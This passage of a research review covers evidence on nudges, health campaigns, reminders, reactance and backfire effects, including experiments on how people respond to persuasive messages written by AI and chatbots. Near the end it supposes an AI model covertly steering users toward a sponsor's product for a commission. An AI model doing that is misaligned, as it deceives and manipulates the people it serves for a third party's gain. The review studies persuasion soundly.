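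There is less evidence over longer periods. *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?* (Mehic, 2026) pooled 42 publications on nudges for greener behaviour and found an average effect of d = 0.30. The effects declined with time, staying reliably above zero up to 60 days after the intervention and varying more after that. This is useful evidence of decay, but the initial effects may be overestimated, since Hardaker and colleagues' average for climate interventions fell to about zero after correction for publication bias.

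### When the energy letters stop

Opower's letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' provide a better test of whether effects last. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) followed 234,000 households at three sites for four to five years. After about two years, a randomly chosen group of the households receiving letters stopped getting them, while the rest kept getting them. Comparing both groups with households that never got a letter shows how much of the effect lasts after the letters stop.

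At a site with daily meter readings, households cut their electricity use within days of the first letter encouraging them to save electricity, but their use then began to rise again. Those who got a letter every three months lost about half of their initial savings within two months. Each new letter prompted another short-term cut. After the first four letters, these cuts became less than a fifth as large, while the overall saving kept growing.

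By the second year, households that received the letters were using about 3% less electricity. When the letters stopped, the saving shrank by only 10 to 20% a year. If it had kept shrinking as fast as it did early on, it would have disappeared within months. Households that kept getting letters saved 50 to 60% more than those whose letters had stopped.

Allcott and Rogers think the repeated letters built up a stock of habits and equipment. A person who turns off the hall light because of a letter may forget to do it the next week. If the letters keep coming, turning it off may become automatic, and when the washing machine breaks, the household may buy an efficient one. But large purchases explain little of the effect. At one site, about 48 per 1,000 households that received letters took part in the utility's schemes for efficient appliances, insulation and heating, compared with 44 per 1,000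 households that didn't.

*Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026) uses house moves to separate the effects of equipment from those of habits. When residents move out, the letters stop and the residents take their habits with them, but insulation and thermostats stay behind. Using 38 field experiments, the researchers compared homes whose former residents had received letters with homes whose former residents hadn't. Half of the energy saving remained in the home, which suggests that about half of it came from changes to the building or its equipment. These changes may be mostly small items that the rebate records miss.

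For years, regulators assumed that households stopped saving energy as soon as Opower stopped sending them letters. Allcott and Rogers calculate that this assumption understated the programme's value by more than half. It would have been about right if households had received a single letter, but it was badly wrong after two years of letters. However, the three sites they studied were Opower's longest-running, and its early customers responded unusually well, so the percentage saved may be lower elsewhere.

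### What automatic pension enrolment leaves behind

Automatic enrolment is the best-known success of nudging. The employer signs new employees up for the company pension without asking them first, and lets them leave if they wish. Some employers add automatic escalation, which raises the contribution every year unless the employee objects. Both are defaults, and neither depends on anyone remembering a message.

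Automatic enrolment gets many more people into pensions, but their retirement savings depend on how much money stays there. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both between 2005 and 2011. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The study wasn't randomized, but an employee's start date decided which rules applied.

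Using the early studies' method, which was based on first-year contributions and assumed that 85% of employees would accept escalation, the researchers estimated that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of income. Their fullest calculation gave 0.6%, which is $300 a year instead of $1,300 for someone earning $50,000. Automatic enrolment alone raised saving by 0.6% of income, adding escalation to it raised saving by a further 0.2%, and introducing both together raised it by 0.8%.

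Part of the difference arises because employees who weren't enrolled automatically catch up. Suppose Ana's employer enrols her at 3% of her salary and she never changes the rate. Ben has to sign up himself, saves nothing in his first year and then chooses 4%. After four years each has saved 12% of a year's salary, so Ana's default has had no effect on her total saving compared with Ben's, even though it worked as designed every month.

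Many employees also refuse the increases. In a larger sample of 21 pension plans, only 43% accepted the first automatic increase, and 29% accepted the third. The rest of the loss happens when people change jobs. Some leave too early to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees withdraw 42% of their total balances as cash. People with small balances are the most likely to cash out, and automatic enrolment creates many small balances.

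Nine firms are a small sample, and employees elsewhere seem more willing to accept escalation. When Choi and colleagues used the higher acceptance rates from Vanguard, a large pension provider, the estimated effect of introducing both policies together rose to 1.1% of income. That is still less than half the early-style estimate, but it is a real gain from changing what happens when an employee does nothing. There are few comparable results from the gym programmes and reminder texts over so long a period.

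### Why standing changes outlast messages

A message has to get someone's attention, and if the behaviour must be repeated, the person has to remember the message or receive it again. A text that gets someone to the gym on Monday does nothing to get them there on Thursday. A pension default, by contrast, keeps deducting contributions from each pay packet without the employee having to think about it, and wall insulation keeps saving heat whether or not the household still cares how its bills compare with the neighbours'. Because undoing either takes effort, the forgetfulness that weakens a message's effect helps to preserve a default. Behavioral Scientist's *Are Repeat Nudges Effective?* describes earlier research in similar terms: lasting change usually requires a change in beliefs, habits or the future cost of acting, while many nudges alter only the immediate choice.

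A standing change lasts only as long as the setting it was made in. An efficient boiler keeps saving energy after the family moves out because it stays with the house. A pension default applies only at the employer that set it, so an employee who leaves may cash in the savings and start again at the lowest contribution rate in the next job. People can also undo a default they dislike enough, as most of those offered escalation did.

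A single message can also have lasting consequences if it only needs to produce one act. People don't have to stay persuaded about a vaccine after the injection, or about insulation after it is installed. If a chatbot persuades someone to exercise every day, the effect has to last, but if it persuades them to set up a monthly donation, the bank will repeat the payment even after they have forgotten the argument. An AI assistant that could set defaults itself wouldn't need to persuade them at all. Measuring how quickly opinions fade after a conversation would miss both of these effects, because neither depends on the person staying persuaded.

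## Why do health messages change minds more than habits?

People can stay persuaded by a health message without acting on it. Someone may leave a talk on heart disease determined to take up running, and a month later still intend to but not have run once. This is called the intention–behaviour gap, and surveys are a poor way to measure it. People who intend to exercise do exercise more than others, but that may be because people who already exercise find it easy to say they will continue.

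Experiments avoid this problem by changing some people's intentions and then checking what they do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people and succeeded in strengthening their intentions. On average, intentions rose by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, about 75% of people who got the intervention had stronger intentions than the average person in the comparison group, but only about 64% did more of the target behaviour than the average person in that group.

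The 47 experiments were selected because they succeeded in changing intentions, so a typical message has a smaller effect on intention than 0.66. This selection also exaggerates the gap between intention and behaviour a little. Some of the experiments qualified because chance inflated their effect on intention, and nothing similar inflated their effect on behaviour.

*Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), a recent synthesis of this research, describes 15 further experiments from the same meta-analysis that barely changed intentions (d = 0.07) but still increased behaviour by 0.20. The first set of experiments had larger effects than these, by 0.59 on intentions and 0.16 on behaviour. Comparing the two sets gives only a rough idea of how much intentions contribute, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

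Later meta-analyses found gaps of different sizes. In 11 experiments on exercise, intentions rose by 0.45 and activity by only 0.15. In 25 experiments on exercise or healthy eating, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41. The experiments that changed intentions most also tended to change behaviour most, so changing minds clearly has some effect on behaviour. But Conner and Norman report that a change in attitude has less effect on things people do often, such as eating, than on things they do occasionally, such as going for cancer screening. It also has less effect when people have to do less of something than when they have to do more.

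### Between intending and doing

Some intentions fade before the time comes to act on them. Conner and Norman cite a study in which the correlation between intention and later behaviour was 0.60 for people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 for people whose intentions wavered. (A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.) Intentions also compete with one another. A parent who intends to run after work may also intend to be home for the children's dinner. In research on exercise, such conflicts weakened the link between intention and action in six tests out of nine.

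Other people still intend to act but forget on the day. Forgetting is the easiest obstacle to remove, because a reminder can prevent it without changing anyone's opinion.

Habits are harder to change than minds. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) describes habits as routines that run automatically and can continue after they have stopped being useful. A commuter who has decided that cycling is better may still pick up the car keys in the morning, because they never had to decide to pick them up.

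Cost and access can also keep people from acting on their intentions. The link between intentions and health behaviour is weaker among people in deprived circumstances. Conner and Norman suggest that the same goal may be harder for them because they have less money, less time or fewer opportunities. A cleaner on night shifts can intend to go for screening as firmly as an office worker and still miss the appointment, and a better leaflet about the benefits of screening would not help.

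### The American anti-drug campaign

The best-documented failure among health campaigns is the US National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign. Congress set aside $1.225 billion for it between 1998 and 2004, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal spending. Most of the money bought television, radio and print advertisements aimed at 9- to 18-year-olds and their parents. Some taught young people how to refuse drugs, some told them that most of their peers didn't use any, and others described the harm drugs do. The White House drug-policy office, which ran the campaign, had consulted more than 200 experts and expected drug use to fall within two to three years.

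The anti-drug advertisements reached their audience. *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) reports that 94% of young people recalled at least one message a month, and the typical young person recalled two or three a week.

A $42.7 million evaluation tracked the results. Interviewers visited 8,117 young people at home and returned up to three times, and 5,126 took part in the last round. The young people heard the sensitive questions through headphones and answered on a touch screen, so nobody else in the house would know their answers. Because the advertisements ran nationwide, the researchers couldn't randomly assign who saw them, and they had no survey from before the campaign. Instead, they compared young people who had seen many advertisements with similar ones who had seen few.

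Young people who had seen more anti-drug advertisements were no more hostile to drugs and no less likely to use marijuana. Most of the differences that did appear were the opposite of what was intended. At the next interview, 82.3% of those who had seen fewer than four advertisements a month said they would definitely not use marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who had seen 12 or more.

In 2002, partly because of early results like these, the organisers changed the campaign to concentrate on the harms of marijuana, aimed it at 14- to 16-year-olds and tested every television advertisement before showing it. In *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign*, Orwin, Cadell and colleagues (2006) found little sign that the new version worked either. Parents who saw the campaign talked to their children more about drugs, but there was little evidence that this affected what the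 children thought or did.

The campaign didn't strengthen young people's intentions, so the intention–behaviour gap can't explain this result. Yet young people remembered the advertisements and rated them favourably.

Hornik and Jacobsohn offer several explanations for the anti-drug campaign's results. One or two short advertisements a week add up to about a minute, which may be too little to add much to what children already hear about drugs from school and parents. Frequent warnings may also suggest that drug use is common, and young people who saw more of the campaign did later hold weaker anti-drug norms. Another possibility is reactance, or resistance to being told what to do.

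The drug-policy office said the study was ill suited to measuring the campaign's impact and that the campaign had since changed. GAO, however, judged the evidence credible and noted that the survey was large enough to detect effects of the size the office had expected. The finding of no benefit is therefore fairly secure. The evidence of harm is weaker, because higher rates of first marijuana use appeared only in some periods and subgroups and could reflect some unmeasured difference between heavy and light viewers.

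### Campaigns and reminders that worked

Tobacco campaigns have a better record. *The Real Cost* was a national campaign by the US Food and Drug Administration to stop young people from taking up smoking. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (Farrelly, Duke and colleagues, 2017) followed 5,185 young people and estimated that the campaign kept about 348,000 young Americans from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. For comparison, about 900,000 young Americans smoked their first cigarette each year. The study relied on differences in exposure, so it has the same weakness as the anti-drug evaluation.

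A longer study casts some doubt on such results. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns* followed students from their last year of high school into adulthood and found no sign that those more exposed to anti-tobacco campaigns were less likely to start smoking. Both findings could be right if advertisements have less effect on people who have reached 18 without smoking.

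The evidence for vaccination reminders is much stronger, because the trials were randomized and very large. In *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024) tested text messages on 3.66 million customers of CVS, an American pharmacy chain. Two rounds of texts a week apart raised the share who got a COVID-19 booster within 30 days by 1.05 percentage points, from about 5% to about 6%. That is a 21% relative increase, or roughly 33,000 extra boosters among the 3.17 million people who got the texts. The texts also raised flu vaccinations by 0.34 percentage points, although they didn't mention flu.

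Most of the gain remained after 90 days, averaging about 0.9 points, so the texts did more than bring appointments forward by a few weeks. But the researchers counted only vaccinations at CVS, so some of the gain may have come from people who would otherwise have been vaccinated by a doctor or at another pharmacy, as in the Californian reminder trials.

Other large trials found similar effects. In *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, 13 of 14 text messages detectably raised booster uptake, by 0.73 to 1.93 percentage points over the 12.39% among patients who got no message. Duckworth and Milkman describe a trial on nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients in which all 22 versions of a flu-vaccine text outperformed sending nothing. Trials this large are better evidence on reminders than the near-zero corrected average from the academic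 nudge literature.

The biggest gain came from Denmark, where health authorities can write to almost every adult through an official electronic mailbox. In *Electronic Nudge Letters to Increase Influenza Vaccination Uptake*, Højbjerg Lassen, Johansen and colleagues (2024) studied letters to adults under 65 with chronic diseases. Among the 57,666 with diabetes, 45.6% of those who got a letter had a flu vaccination, compared with 36.5% of those who didn't, a gain of 9.1 percentage points. A national register recorded the vaccinations, so the gain could not have come from people switching clinics. The letter came from a named hospital doctor a week before the free vaccinations began and included a booking link.

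It was easier for these messages to succeed than for the anti-drug advertisements. The CVS customers had all had their first COVID-19 vaccines, so probably few of them needed convincing that vaccines are safe, and they only had to visit a pharmacy once. A teenager who decides at 13 not to take drugs has to keep refusing for years, often in front of friends.

### Do fear and framing help?

Health messages have small effects on behaviour, even when they appeal to fear or regret. Albarracín and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which information about risk changed behaviour by d = 0.20 and appeals to fear by 0.14. Prompting people to imagine later regret, guilt or shame had a slightly larger effect, at 0.30. Telling patients about their genetic risk of heart disease and diabetes changed neither their diet nor their weight.

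All of these averages may be too high. Albarracín and colleagues left out meta-analyses with extreme publication bias, but they didn't correct the remaining ones for milder bias. Still, the averages are positive, so they don't support the common warning that frightening people usually backfires. Fear mostly seems to have little effect, which fits the anti-drug campaign, where switching to advertisements about harm failed.

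The CVS trial is a better test of wording because the different texts went to similar people at about the same time. Every version said that a booster was "waiting for you", and most added something else.

| What the text added | Gain in boosters within 30 days (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A suggested day, time and pharmacy | 1.20 |
| A warning about high local infection rates | 1.11 |
| The name of the patient's own pharmacy team | 1.10 |
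| A recommendation from the national health agency | 1.08 |
| Nothing | 1.01 |
| A mention of the coming holidays | 0.98 |
| A free return taxi ride | 0.97 |
| Links and a phone number to counter misinformation | 0.95 |

The warning about infection rates, which is the closest of these to a fear appeal, added about a tenth of a percentage point to the plain text. Even the best version did only 0.2 points better, so about five-sixths of its benefit came from reminding people at all. The version that answered misinformation did no better than the plain one. (Perhaps few of these patients believed any, since they had all been vaccinated before.)

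Some letters in the Danish trial stressed what people would gain from the vaccine, and another stressed what they could lose without it. The trial's 9.1-point gain is an average over all six types of letter, so it shows the effect of sending a letter, not of either framing.

### Which obstacles are worth removing?

Albarracín and colleagues compared interventions by what they try to change. They gathered meta-analyses from health, the environment, work and other fields, and averaged the results for each target as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds with and without the intervention. If 30% of the comparison group act, an odds ratio of 2 means that 46% of people act with the intervention, rather than 60%.

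The table below gives some of their averages. The last column shows what each would mean if 30% of people acted without any intervention.

| Target of the intervention | Average odds ratio | Share who would act, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.11 | 32% |
| General attitudes (e.g. towards the environment) | 1.35 | 37% |
| Beliefs | 1.43 | 38% |
| Emotions | 1.60 | 41% |
| Monitoring and reminders | 1.90 | 45% |
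| Attitudes to the behaviour itself | 2.09 | 47% |
| Material incentives | 2.47 | 51% |
| Social support | 2.53 | 52% |
| Habits | 2.65 | 53% |
| Access | 4.89 | 68% |

Interventions that target knowledge change behaviour least, even though knowledge and behaviour are often correlated. The correlation between financial knowledge and sensible financial behaviour is 0.29, but only 0.09 when researchers measure knowledge first and behaviour later. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because behaviour leads to knowledge, as when people learn about pensions because they have one. Changing a belief doesn't guarantee much of an effect either. Some school programmes convinced pupils that ability can grow with effort, but had almost no effect on their academic performance (d = 0.04).

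This low ranking for attitudes seems to conflict with Conner and Norman, who report that interventions that changed attitudes by 0.47 also changed behaviour by 0.38. Two differences explain much of this. Conner and Norman's figures cover only interventions that succeeded in changing attitudes, while Albarracín and colleagues include ones that tried and failed. Attitudes to a specific act also matter more than general ones. Someone who cares about the environment may still dislike cycling to work, and that dislike better predicts how they will travel.

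The order of the table is more reliable than the numbers, because the averages come from different studies of different people, and hardly any compared two targets directly. Social-norms messages, which tell people what others do, have an average odds ratio of 2.20 in this review, but their gain in health studies did not hold up after correction for publication bias. Reminders also look better here than in the largest trial, at CVS, where the gain corresponds to an odds ratio of only about 1.2.

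Access, which has by far the highest average, is an especially mixed category. It includes nearby vaccination sites, which roughly doubled vaccination coverage, small business loans, which had no effect on women's control over household spending, defaults on organ-donation forms, and alcohol taxes, which had an odds ratio of 5.92. Raising the price of alcohol is an odd example of access, and the same review lists pollution taxes under legal sanctions, the category with the lowest average (0.80). Moving alcohol taxes there would bring the two averages closer.

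Better access also doesn't help when access isn't the obstacle. At CVS, reminder texts that offered a free ride worked no better than the reminder alone, although behavioural scientists and members of the public had both predicted that the ride offer would do more than the other texts. Everyone in the trial had reached a vaccination site before, and a ride doesn't provide childcare or time off work.

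A conversational model that only argues can influence knowledge, beliefs and attitudes, so its effects on opinions are a poor guide to its effects on behaviour. It might do more to change behaviour by coaching people through a difficult skill, or by booking an appointment for them while they still intend to go.

### Should policy change individuals or systems?

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, two behavioural scientists who had long favoured cheap interventions aimed at individuals, now think this focus was a mistake. Their 2022 paper, *The i-frame and the s-frame*, contrasts two ways of seeing a social problem. In the individual frame, or i-frame, the problem is people's poor choices within a system, and policy should help them choose better. In the system frame, or s-frame, the problem is the rules, prices and institutions, and policy should change those. A government worried about obesity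 could take an i-frame approach and send people a calorie-counting app, or it could take an s-frame approach and tax sugar and regulate what manufacturers put in food.

They argue that individual-level interventions have had disappointingly modest results, and the evidence on nudges and health messages largely supports this. More importantly, they argue that these interventions draw attention and support away from systemic change. For example, a minister who has launched an app can claim to have acted on obesity. Companies that oppose taxes and regulation have good reason to encourage such interventions, which make the problem look like a matter of personal responsibility.

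Albarracín and colleagues argue that the American COVID-19 vaccination campaign focused too much on confidence in vaccines. They say it would have done better to make vaccines easier to get and to use social support, norms, skills training and incentives.

Milkman and colleagues' study contains much of the case for small interventions such as reminders. They note that vaccine mandates work but are not always popular or feasible, whereas a reminder is cheap and can be sent quickly. Larger measures can also disappoint. Cash rewards did surprisingly little for COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, and in 2021 the White House arranged free rides to vaccination sites with Uber and Lyft without evaluating whether they helped. The distinction between changing individuals and changing systems isn't always clear. Automatic pension enrolment changes an employer's rules, but it works because employees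 tend to stay with the default.

The effects are modest, but even a small benefit is worth having at almost no cost, so the dispute depends on whether the cheap measure replaces a better one. If a health service texts its patients and also opens evening clinics, the texts do no harm, but if it sends the texts to avoid paying for the clinics, Chater and Loewenstein are right. The vaccination trials can't show which happens more often, because they measured vaccinations and not the policies that governments dropped.

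## Do people push back against persuasion, and does AI provoke it less?

One possible reason the American anti-drug campaign failed is reactance, since teenagers don't like adults telling them what to do. Conversational AI seems well placed to avoid reactance, because a chatbot can stay polite through any number of objections and the user can concede a point without anyone else seeing.

### How reactance works

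The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes it in four steps. A person believes they are free to do something, which requires knowing about the option and feeling able to take it. Something then threatens or removes that freedom. This arouses reactance, and the person tries to get the freedom back. For example, a smoker who thinks smoking is nobody else's business may read "You must quit" on a poster, feel irritated and light a cigarette.

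The most obvious way to push back against a restriction is to do the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which underage American students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) lists less direct responses to a warning about binge drinking. People may come to like binge drinking more, spend time with others who do it, criticise whoever issued the warning, or smoke instead, and a campaign would miss all of these if it measured only how much people drank.

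Reactance tends to be stronger when the threatened freedom matters more to the person, when the threat is more severe and when the speaker obviously wants to persuade. An explanation can reduce it. In *Don't touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats, people reported more anger and negative thoughts when a setting was changed without an explanation.

### How researchers measure it

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly. For decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects, blaming it when a message failed or people did the opposite of what the message asked. This was circular, because messages fail for many other reasons.

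As Reynolds-Tylus recounts, two communication researchers, Dillard and Shen, worked around the problem in 2005 by testing whether reactance behaved like anger, like counter-arguing (thinking up objections), like both as separate processes, or like a blend of the two. They gave people forceful or mild messages about flossing and alcohol, and the blend fitted the data best on both topics. A 2013 meta-analysis by Rains, covering 20 studies and 4,942 people, supported the same model.

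Researchers measure the anger by asking people how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry a message made them. They measure the counter-arguing by asking people to write down their thoughts while reading and counting the negative ones. Bad grammar can also make readers angry, so researchers ask separately whether people felt the message threatened their freedom. The usual statements, reproduced in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, include "The message tried to make a decision for me" and "The message tried to manipulate me". Low scores don't rule out manipulation, because people can only report what they notice.

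Commanding words such as "must" reliably provoke some reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found that more threatening language correlated with anger (r = 0.21) and negative thoughts (r = 0.17). The correlation with anger is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.43. Whether a message stressed gains or losses made no detectable difference.

Angrier readers were also less persuaded, but the correlation was only −0.23, so anger accounts for about 5% of the variation in persuasion. Even that may overstate its influence, because people who already disagree with a message are more likely to be angry about it. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 people. The results broadly fitted the theory but varied a lot between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), a news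 summary of that work, describes the link between reactance and persuasion as consistent but fairly weak. Adding more forceful features to a message did not predict a stronger reaction.

### Disliking a message, discounting it and moving the other way

Suppose three people each rate their support for a sugar tax at 40 out of 100, and then read an argument that usually raises support to 50. Ana dislikes the argument because it sounds bossy, but she still moves to 50. Ben discounts it because he doesn't trust the writer, and moves only to 43. Carla is so annoyed that she drops to 35. All three might complain about the message in a survey, but only Carla's response is a backfire, because she moved in the opposite direction.

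Many experiments on reactance compare a forceful message with a mild one, so they can't show whether the forceful message backfired or just persuaded less. If support is 43 after the forceful message and 50 after the mild one, both messages worked as long as support started below 43. Detecting a backfire requires a comparison with people who got no message, or with the same people's earlier views.

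Besides reactance, *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists reluctance to change and concern about deception as reasons people resist. A polite tone won't reassure someone who suspects a lie, though it might satisfy someone who hates taking orders.

### How often do arguments backfire?

The idea that facts backfire became popular through a 2010 paper by two political scientists, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave 130 students a mock news story about the Iraq war, and some versions included a correction saying that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction believed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not.

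That experiment included only 33 conservatives, so a handful of answers determined the result. When Nyhan and Reifler tried again a few months later with a simpler question, the correction made conservatives less likely to hold the false belief. They did find a second backfire, on whether tax cuts had raised government revenue, but none on stem-cell research.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues where a backfire seemed most likely, but no correction reliably produced one. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections worked on 85% of issues for liberals, 96% for moderates and 83% for conservatives. In an early draft covering 36 issues, only the question about Iraqi weapons produced a backfire, and the effect disappeared when the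 researchers simplified the wording (Poynter, 2016).

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three more large experiments, one on a nationally representative sample. They found no backlash either, even under conditions that should have favoured it.

Some apparent backfires are probably noise. If someone rates a belief 6 out of 10 today and would have rated it 8 next week anyway, a correction in between will seem to have strengthened the belief. *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2021) found that backfire rates depended strongly on how consistently people answered a question when asked twice.

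Nyhan now largely agrees with the critics. He writes in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) that later research and news coverage exaggerated the original finding, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

All of this evidence concerns factual claims, and people may react differently to orders about their own lives. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which forceful messages against drinking raised students' alcohol consumption more than mild ones did. An average can also hide a minority who moved the other way. Still, there is little reason to expect a general backfire when an AI argues from evidence, and more reason to expect one when an AI coach tells people when to go to bed.

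### Do people resist a message because an AI wrote it?

If people distrust machines, labelling a message as AI-written should make it less persuasive. This matters for policy because the European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each person read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers randomly told participants that the author was an expert AI model, that it was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author.

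Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The gain was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but chance could easily explain the difference (the 95% interval runs from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 larger). The gain was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label, and the interval excludes a reduction of more than 1.73 points, which is less than a fifth of the average gain. The comparison with no label is more relevant to labelling laws, because text written by humans would usually carry no label.

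A small penalty for the AI label remains possible. About 95% of the people who saw that label believed it. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded everyone who doubted their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older people also responded worse to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points. Few people have firm views on the topics tested, and the label described the AI as an expert, which may have reduced any penalty.

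Other experiments have found larger penalties. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written, and another in which people preferred vaccine messages from human authorities such as the American public health agency. These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding on policy messages. People may rate a message lower because of its author and still change their views as much as everyone else, as Ana did on the sugar tax.

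A third experiment in the survey is harder to reconcile. When people didn't know the source of legal advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's advice than a lawyer's, but this difference disappeared when they knew the source. Perhaps the source matters more when a mistake could be costly. Readers can check an argument for paying student athletes against their own sense of fairness, but few people can check legal advice.

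### Does a polite chatbot provoke less?

*Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* pooled 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients and found that highly reactant patients, who tend to resist direction, did better when therapists were less directive (d = 0.79, a large effect). A chatbot could adapt in the same way, asking questions of a user who resists advice and giving a clear plan to one who wants it. But the studies tested human therapists treating patients, so the finding may not hold for chatbots talking to strangers.

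In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested the tone of a chatbot. They asked 158 Americans to imagine situations in which they were about to ignore good advice, such as ordering fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Each participant told a chatbot about the plan, and it replied in one of three styles. The direct version told them what they should and shouldn't do, while the polite version suggested an alternative. The third seemed to let its disapproval slip before correcting itself, with plenty of "um" and "I mean".

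| Style | Threat to freedom (1–7) | Anger (1–7) | Persuasiveness (1–7) | Answers describing a change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.75 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 11% |
| Polite | 2.00 | 1.73 | 3.44 | 33% |
| Slips and corrections | 2.83 | 2.39 | 3.00 | 22% |

The polite chatbot provoked the least reactance and changed the most plans. A few people who got direct orders said they wanted to do the opposite. One wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". But even for the direct style, average ratings of threat and anger were below the middle of the scale, so most people were not very upset.

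Participants called the polite chatbot bland and generic, and one expected to forget what it had said. The version with slips was more surprising, and some people found it funny, but others found it rude. Dull replies might work well in a single exchange but badly in an app that needs people to come back every day.

The difference may not come from tone alone. In the examples that Cox and colleagues give, the polite replies often include a reason, such as a smaller carbon footprint, while the direct ones only give an order. Participants didn't actually give up a burger, and the plans weren't their own, so they may have cared little about the freedom being threatened. The study is good evidence that a polite chatbot provokes less reactance than a blunt one, but it had no human adviser for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot provokes less than a person.

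Earlier experiments reviewed by Cox and colleagues had mixed results on whether a more human-like adviser provokes less reactance. Commanding advice about diet provoked more reactance when it came as plain text than when it came from a robot that used facial expressions or other non-verbal cues. But when the advice was about environmental behaviour, a more human-like adviser provoked more reactance, especially if it used controlling language. People may also work harder for an adviser they like less. In a study of exercise robots, people found the polite robot friendly but sometimes insincere, and exercised harder with the impolite one.

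Privacy may help too, since someone who changes their mind alone with a chatbot doesn't have to admit to a friend or a doctor that they were wrong. None of these experiments compared a private conversation with a public one, so this is a guess. People may resent advice about their own bodies even from a calm chatbot in private, which could be another reason Google DeepMind's model did worst on health.

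### Why people may resist more outside an experiment

The labelling results reflect what Americans thought of AI in 2024, and distrust could grow as people learn to recognise AI persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that their messages may have stayed persuasive when labelled as AI-written because they were factual and logical, which makes a text credible whoever wrote it. They expect labels to reduce persuasion more if models start using more personal, human-sounding appeals.

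Their labels also identified only the author, not the purpose. "An AI wrote this" is a different warning from "the company behind this AI earns a commission if you agree". Someone who catches an assistant steering them towards a sponsor's product may start to see a sales pitch in all its advice. A visible intent to persuade raises reactance, and suspicion of deceit is a separate reason to resist, so a scandal about one assistant could make people more guarded with others.

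Paid volunteers may also be unusually compliant, and the people most likely to resist may never agree to take part. Cox and colleagues recruited only people who had completed more than 250 earlier tasks on a research website with an approval rate above 97%, and paid each of them £1.20 for about eight minutes. Such people are used to following instructions and have a reason to read to the end. Gallegos and colleagues excluded 124 of their 1,725 recruits for failing an attention check, and some of those may have been people who would ignore a persuasive message in ordinary life.

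Studies could also overstate how much people push back. Participants know that researchers are studying them, so they may be more on guard than someone who asks a familiar assistant which pension to choose. Someone who has asked for advice may also feel less pressure than someone who receives it uninvited.

### What a field test would need

A field test should assign people at random before inviting them to talk to the AI, then follow everyone it invites, including those who decline. Suppose a health service offers 1,000 people a conversation about a vaccine that 40% of them would get anyway. Among the 300 who accept, vaccination rises to 50%, or 30 more people. Some of the 700 who decline resent the invitation, and vaccination among them falls to 37%, or 21 fewer people. The net gain is nine people, or 0.9 percentage points, but a study that recruited only people willing to talk would find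 a gain of 10 points.

To compare AI with people, the test would also need a group who get similar advice from a human in an equally polite tone. A group who hear nothing would show whether either approach backfires. After each contact, the researchers could ask a sample of people the standard questions about threat and anger, to tell whether a poor result came from reactance or from something else. They should also count refusals, early exits and complaints, and use vaccination records to measure the outcome.

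Such a test would have to be large. If resentment cut vaccination from 40% to 38%, researchers would need about 9,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The chatbot study had only 158 participants, but pharmacies have already run text-message trials much larger than the test would need to be.

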